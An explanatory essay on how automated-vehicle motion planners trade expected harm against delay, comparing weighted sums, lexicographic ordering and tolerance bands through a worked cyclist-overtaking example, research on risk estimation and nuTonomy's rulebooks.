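# Lexicographic ordering, weighted sums and tolerance bands in ethical driving decisions

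## The choice a driving planner has to make

The motion planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. It chooses among trajectories, which are planned paths with a speed at every point. Some trajectories put the people nearby in more danger than others, and some get the car to its destination sooner. The safest trajectory is often not the quickest, so the planner needs a rule for how much danger, if any, a saving of time can justify. The weighted sum, the lexicographic order and the tolerance band are three such rules. All three come from the general theory of decisions with several objectives, and they can lead the same car to take different trajectories even in ordinary traffic.

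### From candidate trajectories to a choice

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner built at the Technical University of Munich that follows the usual sequence. The software generates many candidate trajectories from the car's present state and calculates the risk each one poses to every nearby road user. It then sorts the candidates into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and keeps only those in the highest level that isn't empty. It gives each remaining candidate a score, which in normal driving combines risk, progress and comfort. The car follows the trajectory with the best score for a single time step, and the planner starts again from the new position.

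The planner makes this choice once per replanning cycle, which typically lasts about a tenth of a second. An eight-second pass around a cyclist therefore involves about eighty choices, and the car can abandon the manoeuvre halfway if the road ahead changes.

Some planners don't work from a list of candidates. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator) to train an agent that outputs a target speed, a sideways position and a planning time. Polynomial equations then turn these into a trajectory. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, use a numerical optimiser that searches directly for the best plan. Both teams still had to decide how risk counts against progress.

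### How a planner estimates harm

The planner can easily calculate delay by comparing the progress a trajectory makes with the progress the car would make on an empty road. Harm is harder to calculate because it takes a chain of estimates. The result is expected harm, the probability of each injury times its severity, summed over everyone exposed. Expected harm is never zero for a moving car. As Geisslinger and colleagues note, driving means accepting some residual risk, and a vehicle that accepted none would stay where it was, a failure roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

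The collision probability comes from predicting what other road users will do. In the Munich planner, a neural network predicts the most likely path for each road user, with a normal distribution of possible positions around it. The planner compares that distribution with the car's own planned positions to calculate a collision probability for each moment of the trajectory.

Severity comes from crash records. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to crash samples from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, once for protected road users such as car occupants and once for unprotected ones such as cyclists. The result is a harm value H between 0 and 1, scaled to the probability of a serious injury or worse:

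H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The c terms are coefficients from the fit, the last of them depending on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Δv is the effective collision speed for road user A in a collision with B, given their masses m, their speeds v and the angle α between their directions:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 20 km/h in the same direction. The difference in speed is 30 km/h. Because the car is so much heavier, the model calculates that the cyclist's speed changes by 28.3 km/h and the car's by only 1.7 km/h, so the cyclist suffers nearly all the harm if the car hits them while overtaking. The model leaves out property damage and deliberately excludes personal characteristics such as age and gender.

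Multiplying probability by harm gives the risk at each moment. For each pair of road users, Geisslinger's team, like Li and Okhrin, takes the highest value along the trajectory as the overall risk. Adding the values would be wrong because the chance of hitting a cyclist at one instant is not independent of the chance a tenth of a second later.

The resulting number does not account for every source of error. Geisslinger and colleagues include only the uncertainty in predicting other people's movements. They leave out errors in the car's own perception and control, and they concede that bias in the risk model would also bias the ethical decision. Li and Okhrin assume accurate perception too. Instead of predicting the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, they take the path each person followed in the recorded data and add random noise. This is fine for training in simulation, but a car on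 the road could not know that path in advance.

Their collision formula sets the collision probability to zero whenever the outlines of the car and the other road user would not overlap if each kept to its expected path. Taken literally, it assigns the same zero risk to passing a cyclist at thirty centimetres as at two metres, as long as the cyclist is expected to ride straight. This matters because the danger of a close pass comes almost entirely from the chance that the cyclist will not ride straight.

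Tolksdorf and colleagues also argue that risk depends on whose position it is estimated from. A driver with another car in the blind spot is far less certain about that car's next move than the other driver is about theirs, and a collision may hurt one party much more than the other. They criticize the Munich planner for ignoring both asymmetries. The criticism is fair for uncertainty but harder to sustain for severity, since the harm formula above depends on mass and treats unprotected road users separately.

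In 683 simulated scenarios, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared a car that minimised risk only from its own perspective with one that also counted risk as others would estimate it. The second car lowered the risk cost for each other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3% and raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The team had to set by hand how uncertain other people were about the car, because models of that uncertainty are still at an early stage. In one merging scene, this setting alone determined whether the car took a narrow gap or dropped back to a wider one. An estimate of harm therefore depends partly on measurement and partly on modelling choices, and those choices can change the manoeuvre.

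### Everyday trade-offs and trolley dilemmas

Most choices in which these estimates matter involve no crash and nothing a passenger would call a dilemma. Li and Okhrin mention following distances, busy intersections and yielding to pedestrians, and argue that such decisions together determine public safety and whether people see traffic as fair. Deciding how much room to give a cyclist, or when to cross a lane line to pass a stopped van, is a similar choice. *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some “Rule Breaking”*, from the driving technology supplier Aptiv, describes a double-parked truck that blocks the lane, so that a car can only get round it by crossing a solid marking. Crossing exposes the car to oncoming traffic for a few seconds, while waiting may delay it by minutes.

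Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, in work that North Carolina State University (2025) announced, call mundane, low-stakes traffic decisions underexplored. Research has focused instead on versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driving version, a collision is unavoidable and the car must "choose" its victim.

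*From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for replacing driverless dilemmas with tests of common sense. A person who passes a driving test has shown competence in a handful of situations, and society presumes, rightly or wrongly, that common sense will cover the rest. De Freitas and colleagues argue that automated vehicles do not get that presumption and probably should not, so somebody has to test them for common sense directly. Driverless dilemmas are poorly suited to this because engineers and lawyers can do little with them. The researchers propose keeping the diagnostic approach of putting the vehicle in a situation and seeing what it does, but changing the premises substantially and making the resulting tests part of testing on the rules of the road. According to Inside Autonomous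 Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*, the paper's standard is that behaviour should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

The same researchers describe the everyday problem as a hierarchy of preferences, for instance safety first, road rules second and the flow of traffic third. They add that one must also know when to violate the rules and by how much. Writing down the ranking is easy. Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to violate a rule and by how much, since the size of the violation has to be specified as a number.

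An earlier paper by De Freitas and others, *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, called the arguments built on such cases "too contrived to be of practical use". One problem is that a trolley case fixes the result of each option in advance, while in a real accident scenario nobody knows the results with certainty, a point that *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* takes from work by Nyholm and Smids. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) adds that there is no evidence of human drivers facing instant decisions between two fatal outcomes with no alternative.

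Some people in the industry say the dilemma cannot arise. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, published by the French motoring site Caradisiac in August 2026, reports that view from David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo. He calls the trolley problem a myth because, in theory, a self-driving car could always prevent the accident. The site's editors add a sceptical "Really?", with good reason, since a child can run out from between parked cars too close for any vehicle to stop. Geisslinger's planner has a separate cost function that counts only risk, for use when no valid trajectory is left, so its designers evidently expect this to happen. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* reports that the major companies hope for a future without accidents but acknowledge that, for now, a rare unavoidable collision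 can happen.

It is defensible, then, to say that trolley cases are rare, but not that they never happen. Their rarity also doesn't settle whether they are worth studying. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and maintains that trolley cases can still inform the ethics of these vehicles. A planner has to choose between safety and time on nearly every trip, regardless of who is right about trolley cases.

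### A car behind a cyclist

Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their maximum acceptable risk with the example of a car behind cyclists. The car stays behind them because that keeps the risk within the limit and overtaking would not. The choice is harder when there are several ways to pass and they are all within the limit.

In this example, a car has caught up with a cyclist on a two-lane road with some oncoming traffic, and its planner can choose from four trajectories. All the numbers are invented. Harm is measured in expected serious injuries per million such encounters, and delay in seconds over the whole encounter. The planner has to estimate delay as well as harm, because the encounter lasts longer than any single plan.

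| Trajectory | What the car does | Expected harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stays behind the cyclist | 1.00 | 40 |
| B | Waits for a gap and passes wide | 1.02 | 12 |
| C | Passes sooner, with less room | 1.60 | 10 |
| D | Passes at once and close | 3.00 | 2 |

Going from A to B saves 28 seconds and adds 0.02 to expected harm, or one more serious injury in every fifty million encounters. Going from A to D saves 38 seconds and adds two serious injuries per million encounters. The table treats these figures as exact, but a real planner could hardly distinguish 1.00 from 1.02, given how much the modelling choices described above can change an estimate.

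An objective is a quantity that the planner tries to minimise. Here the primary objective, which takes priority, is expected harm (h), and the secondary objective is delay (d). The feasible set consists of all the trajectories that the car can physically follow and that break no fixed constraint. In the example, this set is {A, B, C, D}.

Trajectory x dominates trajectory y if x is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on at least one:

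h(x) ≤ h(y) and d(x) ≤ d(y), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

Nobody who cares only about harm and delay has a reason to choose a dominated trajectory. If the planner also found a pass with a harm of 1.30 and a delay of 15, B would dominate it, being both safer and quicker, and the planner could discard it without weighing delay against harm. The trajectories that remain after all dominated ones are removed form the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other.

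In the example, harm rises at every step down the table (1.00, 1.02, 1.60, 3.00) while delay falls (40, 12, 10, 2). The safer of any two trajectories is therefore also the slower, so neither dominates the other and all four lie on the front. Even D, with three times the harm of A, stays on the front, because dominance depends only on whether an objective gets worse, not how much. Better sensors or a faster computer would make the numbers more accurate but would not by themselves choose among the four. Choosing requires a further rule, and Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that striking the balance currently falls mainly to the vehicle's designer.

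The three rules, applied to a harm and a delay for each trajectory, are these:

- **Weighted sum:** multiply expected harm by a fixed weight w, add the delay, and choose the trajectory with the lowest score w·h + d.
- **Lexicographic order:** choose the trajectory with the lowest expected harm, and use delay only to decide between trajectories whose harm is exactly equal.
- **Tolerance band:** find the lowest expected harm available, keep every trajectory whose harm is within a set amount δ of it (the band width), and choose the one with the least delay among those.

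## How weighted sums trade safety against delay, and where they fail

### The weight as a price

In the weighted sum w·h + d, the delay d is in seconds, so w·h must be in seconds too. The weight w is therefore the number of seconds of delay worth accepting to avoid one unit of expected harm h. In the cyclist example, w = 100 means that one more serious injury per million encounters counts the same as 100 extra seconds in every encounter.

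| Trajectory | Score | w = 1 | w = 100 | w = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stays behind) | 1.00w + 40 | 41.0 | 140 | 2,040 |
| B (waits, passes wide) | 1.02w + 12 | 13.0 | 114 | 2,052 |
| C (sooner, less room) | 1.60w + 10 | 11.6 | 170 | 3,210 |
| D (at once and close) | 3.00w + 2 | 5.0 | 302 | 6,002 |

The ranking of two trajectories flips at the weight w where w times the extra harm equals the time saved. D is 10 seconds quicker than B but adds 1.98 units of harm, so the car chooses D when 1.98w is less than 10, or w is below about 5.05. B is 28 seconds quicker than A and adds 0.02 units, so the car chooses B from there up to w = 1,400. Above 1,400, it chooses A and stays behind the cyclist. It does not choose C at any weight.

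A weight of 1,400 means accepting 1,400 seconds of delay in each of a million encounters to avert one serious injury, a total of 1.4 billion seconds, or about 44 years. A designer who wants the car to choose A over B must accept at least that much delay per injury averted. The lower threshold, 5.05, is equivalent to about 58 days per injury.

Governments make the same kind of comparison when they decide which road schemes to build, using one money value for an hour of travel and another for preventing an injury. At a round $20 an hour, 44 years of delay costs about $7.8 million and 58 days about $28,000. Any value for preventing a serious injury between those two amounts leads to B. Official values in the United States and western Europe range from a few hundred thousand dollars to somewhat over a million, all well within those limits, so the exact value doesn't affect this choice, though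 it easily could with other invented numbers. The sum also counts only one person's time. With four people in the car, the same delay would be worth four times as much.

### What the rule assumes, and the case for it

The formula assumes a constant exchange rate between harm and delay. The fortieth second of delay counts as much as the first, and a unit of harm counts the same whether the total is one or three. A passenger who doesn't notice a ten-second delay but misses a train because of a forty-second one would disagree about the delay. A constant rate is easier to defend for harm, because at risks of a few in a million, each additional expected injury adds the same amount of harm wherever on the scale it falls. The formula also assumes that the two objectives simply add, which someone would reject if they thought saving time should count for less when the cyclist is already in more danger.

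A weighted sum is easy for the designer to work with. It ranks every pair of trajectories, and the ranking is transitive, so if B beats C and C beats D, then B beats D. The planner needs only one optimisation. With positive weights, the winner is never a dominated trajectory, a standard theorem that *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates. The ratio of the safety weight to the delay weight is a single number that a regulator or a cyclists' organisation can read and dispute.

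There is also an argument for using the same weight everywhere, because a single weight rules out combinations of choices that leave a fleet with more harm and more delay than necessary. Suppose a fleet stays behind the cyclist in half of all encounters (A) and passes at once and close in the other half (D), perhaps because two teams tuned the software for two cities. Its average harm is 2.00 and its average delay is 21 seconds. If every car took B instead, the averages would fall to 1.02 and 12 seconds. Compared with B, the cars in one city are delayed 28 seconds longer for a tiny gain in safety, while those in the other save 10 seconds but are much less safe.

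*Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2022) builds on this reasoning from decision analysis. It presents a generic tree of objectives for managing an automated vehicle, explores attributes for measuring them, and provides multiattribute utility functions for combining the measurements. These functions generalise the weighted sum. They can score each objective on a curve instead of a straight line before combining the scores, so they can represent the passenger with the train to catch. Caballero and colleagues made each of these components adjustable to a stakeholder's ethical perspective and built a simulation in which governments, manufacturers and others can examine the trade-offs. On this view, it is better to state the rate at which a planner trades safety for time, because any planner that sometimes passes cyclists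 already makes that trade.

It is less clear who should choose the rate. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) considers universal agreement on a vehicle's programmed morality unlikely and suggests giving designers, owners and policymakers a set of ready-made utility models to choose from. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports finding no work on how to measure how well a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects. By its anecdotal account, developers often train a system on a candidate function, watch how it drives and judge the result subjectively, so even an explicit rate can rest on someone's impression of a few test drives.

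### A trajectory that no weight can reach

C is on the Pareto front but still cannot win, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take four-fifths of B's score and one-fifth of D's:

0.8 × (1.02w + 12) + 0.2 × (3.00w + 2) = 1.416w + 10

C's score is 1.60w + 10, which is higher for every positive w. An average of two numbers can't be lower than both of them, so at least one of B and D always scores below C. Which one it is depends on the weight. (At w = 0 only delay counts, and D wins outright.)

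On a graph of harm against delay, the straight line from B to D passes through a harm of 1.416 at a delay of 10 seconds. C has the same delay but more harm, so it lies in a dent in the front, on the far side of the line from the low-harm, low-delay corner. A weighted sum in effect slides a straight ruler from that corner towards the points and picks the first one it touches. Changing w tilts the ruler, but at every tilt it touches another point before C. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the usual terms, calling points that some weighted sum can reach "supported" and points like C "unsupported".

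In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) argued geometrically that, in general, varying the weights yields points from every part of the front only if the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents. If the front curves inward along its whole length, the method finds only the two ends, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024). A driving planner would then find either the safest trajectory or the quickest, but no compromise between them.

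Dents in the Pareto front can be expected in driving because many of the choices are between separate manoeuvres. The front has no dents if the feasible set and all the objectives are convex, but a convex feasible set requires any blend of two feasible plans to be feasible too. A blend of staying behind the cyclist and passing may leave the car alongside the bicycle, facing oncoming traffic.

The planner's inability to choose C matters little if only the average over a fleet counts. Cars that took B in four encounters out of five and D in the fifth would average the same 10 seconds of delay as C with less harm, 1.416 against 1.60. But the cyclist in the fifth encounter would get the close pass, at nearly twice the harm of C. A designer who thinks each pass has to be defensible on its own, and who wants the quickest one with a harm below 2, has good reason to choose C, but no weight will make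 the planner choose it.

Changing the formula can help. If the planner squares the harm before weighting it, C wins, but only for weights between about 1.24 and 1.32. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compares weighted sums with three other ways of reducing two objectives to one score, and notes that the choice affects whether unsupported regions can be reached at all. But squaring gives up the constant exchange rate, and it is hard to say why the second expected injury in a million encounters should count for more than the first.

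Das and Dennis also examined how evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced results, even on a convex front. Similarly, in the cyclist example, an engineer who tried w = 100, 200 and so on up to 2,000 would get B thirteen times, a tie at 1,400 and A six times. D would never appear, so the engineer might conclude that the planner could not produce a close pass.

### No limit on the harm that saved time can buy

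With any finite weight, a weighted sum lets a large enough time saving outweigh any given harm. At w = 100, the planner ranks B well above D, because D's additional harm counts as 198 seconds of delay and D saves only 10. Suppose oncoming traffic is so dense that waiting for a wide gap takes 200 seconds longer than passing at once. The planner now ranks D above B, although the close pass puts the cyclist in exactly as much danger as before. Raising the weight to 1,000 only increases the time saving needed for this reversal from 198 to 1,980 seconds.

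A defender of the rule can reply that this is what a trade-off means, and that a long enough delay is serious, as it would be for an ambulance. The reply is weaker for an ordinary trip, where the long delay comes from bad luck with traffic and avoiding it puts the cyclist at risk. Most people would presumably say that whether a close pass at a given speed is acceptable doesn't depend on the length of the queue.

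### Units and surroundings

Nobody can judge a published weight without knowing how harm and delay are defined and which units they are measured in. The same trade-off gives w = 100 if harm is measured in injuries per million encounters and w = 100,000,000 if it is measured in injuries per encounter. Either weight must be divided by 60 if delay is measured in minutes instead of seconds.

To avoid awkward units, engineers often rescale each objective so that the best available option scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The effective weight on harm then depends on which trajectories are being compared. In the example, harm runs from 1 to 3 and delay from 2 to 40 seconds, so equal weights on the rescaled objectives treat 2 units of harm as equivalent to 38 seconds of delay. This gives w = 19 seconds per unit of harm, and the planner chooses B. If the software adds a reckless pass with a harm of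 21 and a delay of 1 second, the ranges become 20 units and 39 seconds, and w falls to 1.95. The planner then switches from B to D, which passes the cyclist closely, even though the reckless pass itself is not chosen.

Fixed reference scales prevent this, but the trade-off between risk and delay can still change with the scene because of how the planner adds up risk. One term in Geisslinger's cost function is the average risk over all detected road users. If a cyclist faces a risk r and everyone else almost none, the average is about r/2 with two road users and r/10 with ten. The reward for progress does not shrink in the same way, so this term protects the same cyclist less in a busy street than in an empty one. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that one set of weights remains valid however many people are present. This keeps the term within a steady range,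 but the weight given to each person's risk then depends on how many others are detected.

### Small changes of weight and very large weights

The planner in the example chooses D at w = 5.0 and B at w = 5.1, so a two per cent increase in the weight cuts the cyclist's expected harm by two-thirds. The choice does not change between w = 5.1 and w = 1,399. Any rule that picks from a short list will have such jumps, but the weighted sum treats the two options at the jump as equally good, even though one is three times as dangerous as the other.

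Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, found the same behaviour in a simulation much like the cyclist example. They adapted the scenario from a real case in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist where overtaking was illegal, while a human driver ahead overtook anyway. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can follow the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

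The researchers scored each trajectory from 0 to 1 on behalf of three people, rather than scoring harm and delay. The policymaker's score is higher when the vehicle keeps to its lane, the driver's when the driver isn't stuck, and the cyclist's when the cyclist has enough room and isn't followed for long. The total is a weighted sum of the three scores, reduced by a further factor when the weights are unequal. This factor is the same for all four trajectories, so it cannot change which one scores highest unless it falls to zero and makes them all tie.

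With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the overtake with the large gap, and giving more to the policymaker favoured staying behind. Suryana and colleagues report that minor shifts in the weights could abruptly change which option ranked first, and conclude that designers need to set the weights carefully.

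The three equal weights favoured the close pass, the manoeuvre that most cyclists would like least, probably as much because of the scoring as because of the weights. Passing one metre inside the cyclist's safety threshold lowers the cyclist's score for room by only about 18%, and that score is averaged over the whole trajectory, so a brief close pass hardly affects it. Following for a long time, by contrast, lowers both the driver's score and the cyclist's. The Munich planner uses the highest risk at any moment instead of an average, which would make the close pass count in full.

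One response to these problems is to imitate strict priority by making the weight on safety very large. Gerdes and Thornton (2015), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that this works only to an extent. When some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the optimisation problem can become poorly conditioned, so that tiny changes in the input produce large changes in the answer. A car may then receive rapidly changing commands or take extreme actions. With w = 1,000,000 in the cyclist example, a difference of 0.0001 in estimated harm counts as much as 100 seconds of delay, which is more than the whole range of delays on the list. No planner can estimate harm that precisely, so noise in the estimate would determine the manoeuvre.

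Gerdes and Thornton see the same difficulty in Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly not believing is so great. In both cases, a large enough penalty can outweigh everything else in the calculation, however small its probability.

They propose instead to take the most important goals out of the sum and make them constraints. The designer requires the car to avoid collisions however sharply it must steer, instead of weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel. They describe this as a move from a consequentialist approach, which minimises cost, to a deontological one, which enforces rules. The car would then never collide with anyone if some feasible set of actions could prevent it. Constraints can conflict, however. If the car can avoid another vehicle only by crossing into the adjacent lane against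 the flow of traffic, it still has to choose an action even though it can't satisfy both the collision rule and the lane rule.

### The Munich planner and its successors

The planner that Geisslinger's team presented in 2022 combines weights with a constraint. Geisslinger and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Earlier researchers had tried to build single ethical frameworks, such as deontology or consequentialism, into driving software. The Munich team argued that no single principle distributes risk acceptably and put several into one weighted cost:

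J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk over all road users, which the team calls the Bayes principle. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises inequality. J_M depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however improbable, and draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of prioritising the worst-off. J_R gives less weight, but never zero, to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

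These terms can favor different trajectories. Suppose one trajectory gives the cyclist a risk of 4 and the car's passenger none, while another gives each of them 2.5. The first has the lower average risk, 2 against 2.5, but the difference between the two people's risks is 4, compared with 0 for the second. With equal weights, the terms add up to 6 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the planner chooses the second trajectory, which has more total risk but shares it evenly.

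The constraint is the maximum acceptable risk. It limits how much risk can be accepted to save time, which a weighted sum alone does not do. It can also make it possible to choose trajectories that no weight alone could select. In the cyclist example, a cap of 2.00 on harm removes D, so C is chosen for any weight below about 3.45. Geisslinger's team did not say where the cap should be. They suggest the present safety level of human drivers as a first indication and add that public acceptance will require significantly greater safety.

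The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on roads from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recorded from real traffic and others were built by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero under all three planners, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner's own car faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk, since a collision hurts them more.

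The simulated accidents supported this less clearly. Harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the team attributes partly to inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility term out of the tests.

Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the remaining principles equal weights in these tests, as an example rather than a recommendation. Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. A collision with a probability of 0.001 and a harm value of 0.5 contributes a risk of 0.0005 to the Bayes term before averaging, while the worst-off term, which ignores probability, starts from 0.5. The formula shrinks that harm by raising it to a power γ, which would have to be about 11 to bring it down to 0.0005.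 The tests show that a planner with these terms can protect people outside the car better than one that ignores them, but the team reported only one set of weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on them. The team wanted the final values to come from a social consensus, and they planned user studies to find out what people prefer.

Later in 2023, in the same journal, Lukas Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised how the planner balances its principles. According to Suryana and colleagues' summary, they argued that such models lack transparency about how designers select the principles, how the software resolves conflicts between them, and how the decisions fit legal and social expectations. Anyone can see the weights, because the formula and the code are public, so the complaint is best understood as being that nobody has explained why the weights should have those values.

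The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that it would take the software from simulation to the road in its research vehicle EDGAR. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) aimed to improve the neural network that predicts other people's movements and kept the principle of choosing the trajectory with the lowest cost. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tried to derive the weights from people's judgements of driving scenarios. Their participants came from a Dutch university, so the resulting values can't yet stand for society in general.

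Li and Okhrin, who object that earlier planners often require careful tuning, kept Geisslinger's way of measuring risk but let the training process set the weight. Their agent looks for the driving policy π that solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of: J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

Here J is the reward for ordinary driving goals, D is the accumulated risk and η is the limit on D. The multiplier λ acts as the weight w, rising during training while D is above η and falling when D is below it. The designer therefore sets η instead of choosing a weight for safety. Unlike the cap in the Munich planner, η limits an expected total over the whole drive, so a policy can pass one cyclist too closely and still meet the limit if it drives carefully enough the rest of the time.

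## How lexicographic ordering puts safety first, and where it fails

### The order and how a planner computes it

A lexicographic order has no weight for a designer to set. With expected harm h and delay d, trajectory x ranks above trajectory y if

h(x) < h(y), or h(x) = h(y) and d(x) < d(y).

The name comes from dictionaries, which put "azure" before "bat" because of the first letter, whatever letters follow. Longer lists of objectives work the same way. If f₁, f₂, …, fₙ are the objectives from most to least important, x ranks above y if there is a position k such that

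f₁(x) = f₁(y), …, fₖ₋₁(x) = fₖ₋₁(y), and fₖ(x) < fₖ(y).

The first objective on which the two trajectories differ settles the comparison, and the planner ignores everything below it.

The usual way to find the winner is sequential solving, also called the preemptive method. It takes one optimisation per objective, where a weighted sum takes one in total:

1. Minimise expected harm over all feasible trajectories. Call the result H*.
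2. Minimise delay over the feasible trajectories with h(x) = H*.

If there is a third objective, the lowest delay found in step 2 becomes another constraint, and the planner minimises the third objective over the remaining trajectories. If the solver stops at a poor local solution in step 1, the error affects every later step.

In the cyclist example, step 1 gives H* = 1.00. Only A, staying behind the cyclist, has that harm, so it is the only option left for step 2. Suppose the planner also found another trajectory that stays behind the cyclist and has a harm of exactly 1.00, but loses 37 seconds instead of 40 because the car speeds up faster once the cyclist turns off. Both would pass step 1, and step 2 would pick the quicker one.

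Lexicographic ordering always chooses a trajectory on the Pareto front. Any trajectory that dominated the chosen one would have less harm, or equal harm and less delay, and so would have ranked higher. But the ordering selects only from the safest end of the front, so it can never choose B, C or D while A is available.

### What strict priority avoids

Lexicographic ordering uses no exchange rate between harm and time, so nobody has to defend one. B (waiting and passing wide) also stays above D (passing at once and close) however long the wait, whereas dense traffic reversed their order under the weighted sum.

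Lexicographic ordering also avoids some technical problems. Measuring delay in minutes, or harm per encounter instead of per million encounters, does not affect the ranking, because the ranking depends only on which of two numbers is smaller. Adding a reckless pass to the list cannot change the choice among the other trajectories. The Munich planner divided risk by the number of road users, which gave a cyclist less protection in a busy street. Under lexicographic ordering, this division would have no effect, because the divisor is the same for every trajectory in a scene.

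A ranking also settles conflicts between constraints, which Gerdes and Thornton's proposal to turn the most important goals into constraints leaves unresolved. Halder, Christ and Althoff give the example of a car at a red light that is blocking an emergency vehicle and can clear the way only by crossing on red. If the rule against blocking emergency vehicles ranks above the rule about red lights, the car crosses. Engineers often propose ranked constraints to avoid tuning them against each other.

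A regulator or judge can understand the ranking "safety, then traffic rules, then delay" more easily than a weight such as w = 100, which needs its units explained. A ranking is also easy to check against a log. If the list of candidates contains a trajectory with lower estimated harm than the one the car took, the planner violated the ranking. The auditor still has to examine how the planner estimated harm, since a mistake there can matter as much as a badly chosen weight.

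### Rulebooks

The most developed version of this idea for driving comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving company that belonged to Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that assigns every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order. It forbids no outcome outright, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to take the least bad one.

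Much therefore depends on how violations of a rule are measured. A rule for a 45 km/h limit could give 0 to a car that stays below the limit and 1 to any other, but if a car had to break the limit, a small excess would then score the same as a large one. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car is above the limit, possibly multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

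In the priority order, two rules can have different ranks, share a rank, or have no ranking between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When all the rules are ranked from highest to lowest with no ties, this definition reduces to the lexicographic order.

When some rules are unranked, some trajectories cannot be compared. In one of the team's examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The top rule penalises getting stuck, so both ways of passing rank above stopping. Squeezing past breaks a lower rule about keeping clear of obstacles, and crossing the boundary breaks a lower rule about keeping to the lane. The rulebook doesn't rank these two rules against each other,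 so it doesn't determine how the car should pass.

Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because a specification can leave open matters its writers don't care about. The planner must still choose a trajectory, so developers add priorities until every pair of trajectories is comparable. The planner for the company's Renault Zoe research vehicle crossed the lane boundary when clearance was ranked first, but stayed in the lane and passed closer to the obstacle when lane keeping was ranked first.

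They also prove that developers can rank two unranked rules, add a new rule at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank into one score without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. A national authority could therefore fix the upper part of a rulebook and leave the rest to manufacturers, which is roughly what the team recommends for safety and liability. But the merged score may be a weighted sum, so exchange rates between rules can return within a rank. In one experiment, the team combined a penalty for changing lanes too close to an intersection with a penalty for turning, and the path depended on the constant used to combine them.

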